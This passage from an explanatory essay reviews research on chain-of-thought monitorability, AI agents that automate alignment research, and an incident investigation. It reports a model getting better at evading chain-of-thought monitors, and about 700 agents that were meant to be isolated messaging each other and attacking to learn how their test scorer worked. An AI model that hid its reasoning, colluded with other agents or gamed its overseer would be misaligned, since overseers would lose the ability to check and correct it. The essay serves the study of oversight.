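OpenAI ran experiments on how much grading it takes to distort a model's reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model had. The experiments are good evidence for the properties OpenAI tested, such as whether the model sounds more confident in its reasoning. Rare admissions of a bad motive might disappear at a different rate, and Redwood suggested testing for that directly.

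The accidents may also matter less than ordinary training. Redwood points out that a new model can inherit uninformative reasoning from earlier models whose outputs it copies, and that rewarding good-looking answers can change the reasoning even when no grader reads it. A reader of the review added that a model could learn from copying an earlier model's reasoning that its own thoughts should look respectable, whether or not the earlier model was hiding anything.

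OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives these concerns some support. It studies how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains, treating both abilities as warning signs. Base models that were better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

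Researchers from several laboratories warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that readable reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their training decisions would affect it. By November 2026, OpenAI had found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but doubts that this will last.

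This complicates iterated amplification, because every round trains a student on model-generated data and some versions add reinforcement learning. If each round makes the student slightly better at controlling its visible reasoning, overseers will have to rely on other evidence of what it knows, such as its internal activity, while its answers also become harder for people to check.

### Models that design the training

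In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported that AI agents could find training methods that make other models behave better. The agents, which all ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each problem, the process was:

1. Four agents surveyed published methods.
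2. Five researcher agents proposed methods of their own and described each one in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor model read the code and rejected any method that used test data, or training data generated by Claude or another stronger model.
4. Each approved method trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and published the result to all five agents, who then tried again for up to 48 hours.

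The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. One low share reduces the geometric mean more than it reduces the ordinary average. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4.

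For all ten problems, the best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards a single test instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

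The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat this as a direct contest. The cost difference is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, so five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, excluding computation for training and testing.

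Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to the results. In this study, people left the search for methods to the agents, but they still chose which problems to work on and built the tests that defined success.

This is amplification in a loose sense, since several copies of a strong model worked together to produce training for another model. But Claude never acted as a teacher. Iterated amplification uses the helpers' answers as training data, whereas here a rule barred using Claude's outputs as data. The rule was meant to ensure that improvements came from the method, and it also prevented the trained model from picking up Claude's traits the way students in the subliminal learning experiments picked up their teachers' traits.

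Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing tests partly for safety, because an automated researcher's mistakes may go unnoticed when only human judgement can determine whether a solution works. Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that depend on such judgement. The study therefore supports using models to improve training when a good test exists, but doesn't address what happens when the models must help to build the test. Anthropic had tried something closer to that problem in April 2026, when nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker supervisor, but those copies also had a server that scored each idea.

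### Tracing behaviour back to training

Failures in incidents with powerful models are easier to identify than their causes. After the Hugging Face attack, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, wrote the 2018 outline of iterated amplification. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

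About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be acting mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. This is a more active form of gaming the signal, because the agents sought information about their overseer instead of stumbling on a flaw in it.

The finding has limits. The agents attacked during a test, so their interest in the scorer came from earlier training, but the investigation did not establish which part. The records were also unreliable. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

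According to The Decoder, METR has since called for deeper investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it, and whether the developer's planned remedies deal with the cause. Such work could take weeks or months. The most direct test would be to repeat the training without the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour disappears, as OpenAI did on a small scale with GPT-5.4 Instant. Developers rarely publish such comparisons. Chen and colleagues could run hundreds because each took half an hour on one processor.

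Without comparison runs, outsiders depend heavily on what a developer chooses to report. When Redwood reviewed OpenAI's evidence on exposed reasoning, OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions but kept the scale of the training secret for commercial reasons. Redwood found the argument reasonable if readers trusted OpenAI to fill the gaps honestly, but not at all convincing if they assumed it had reported selectively. Reports that go against a developer's interests, such as admissions of accidental grading, are easier to believe, though they cover only the mistakes the company has found.

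OpenAI has begun to give outsiders more information about its models. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months testing several claims, including that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers. The team will have access to training data and to models saved during training. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed from the published report, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.
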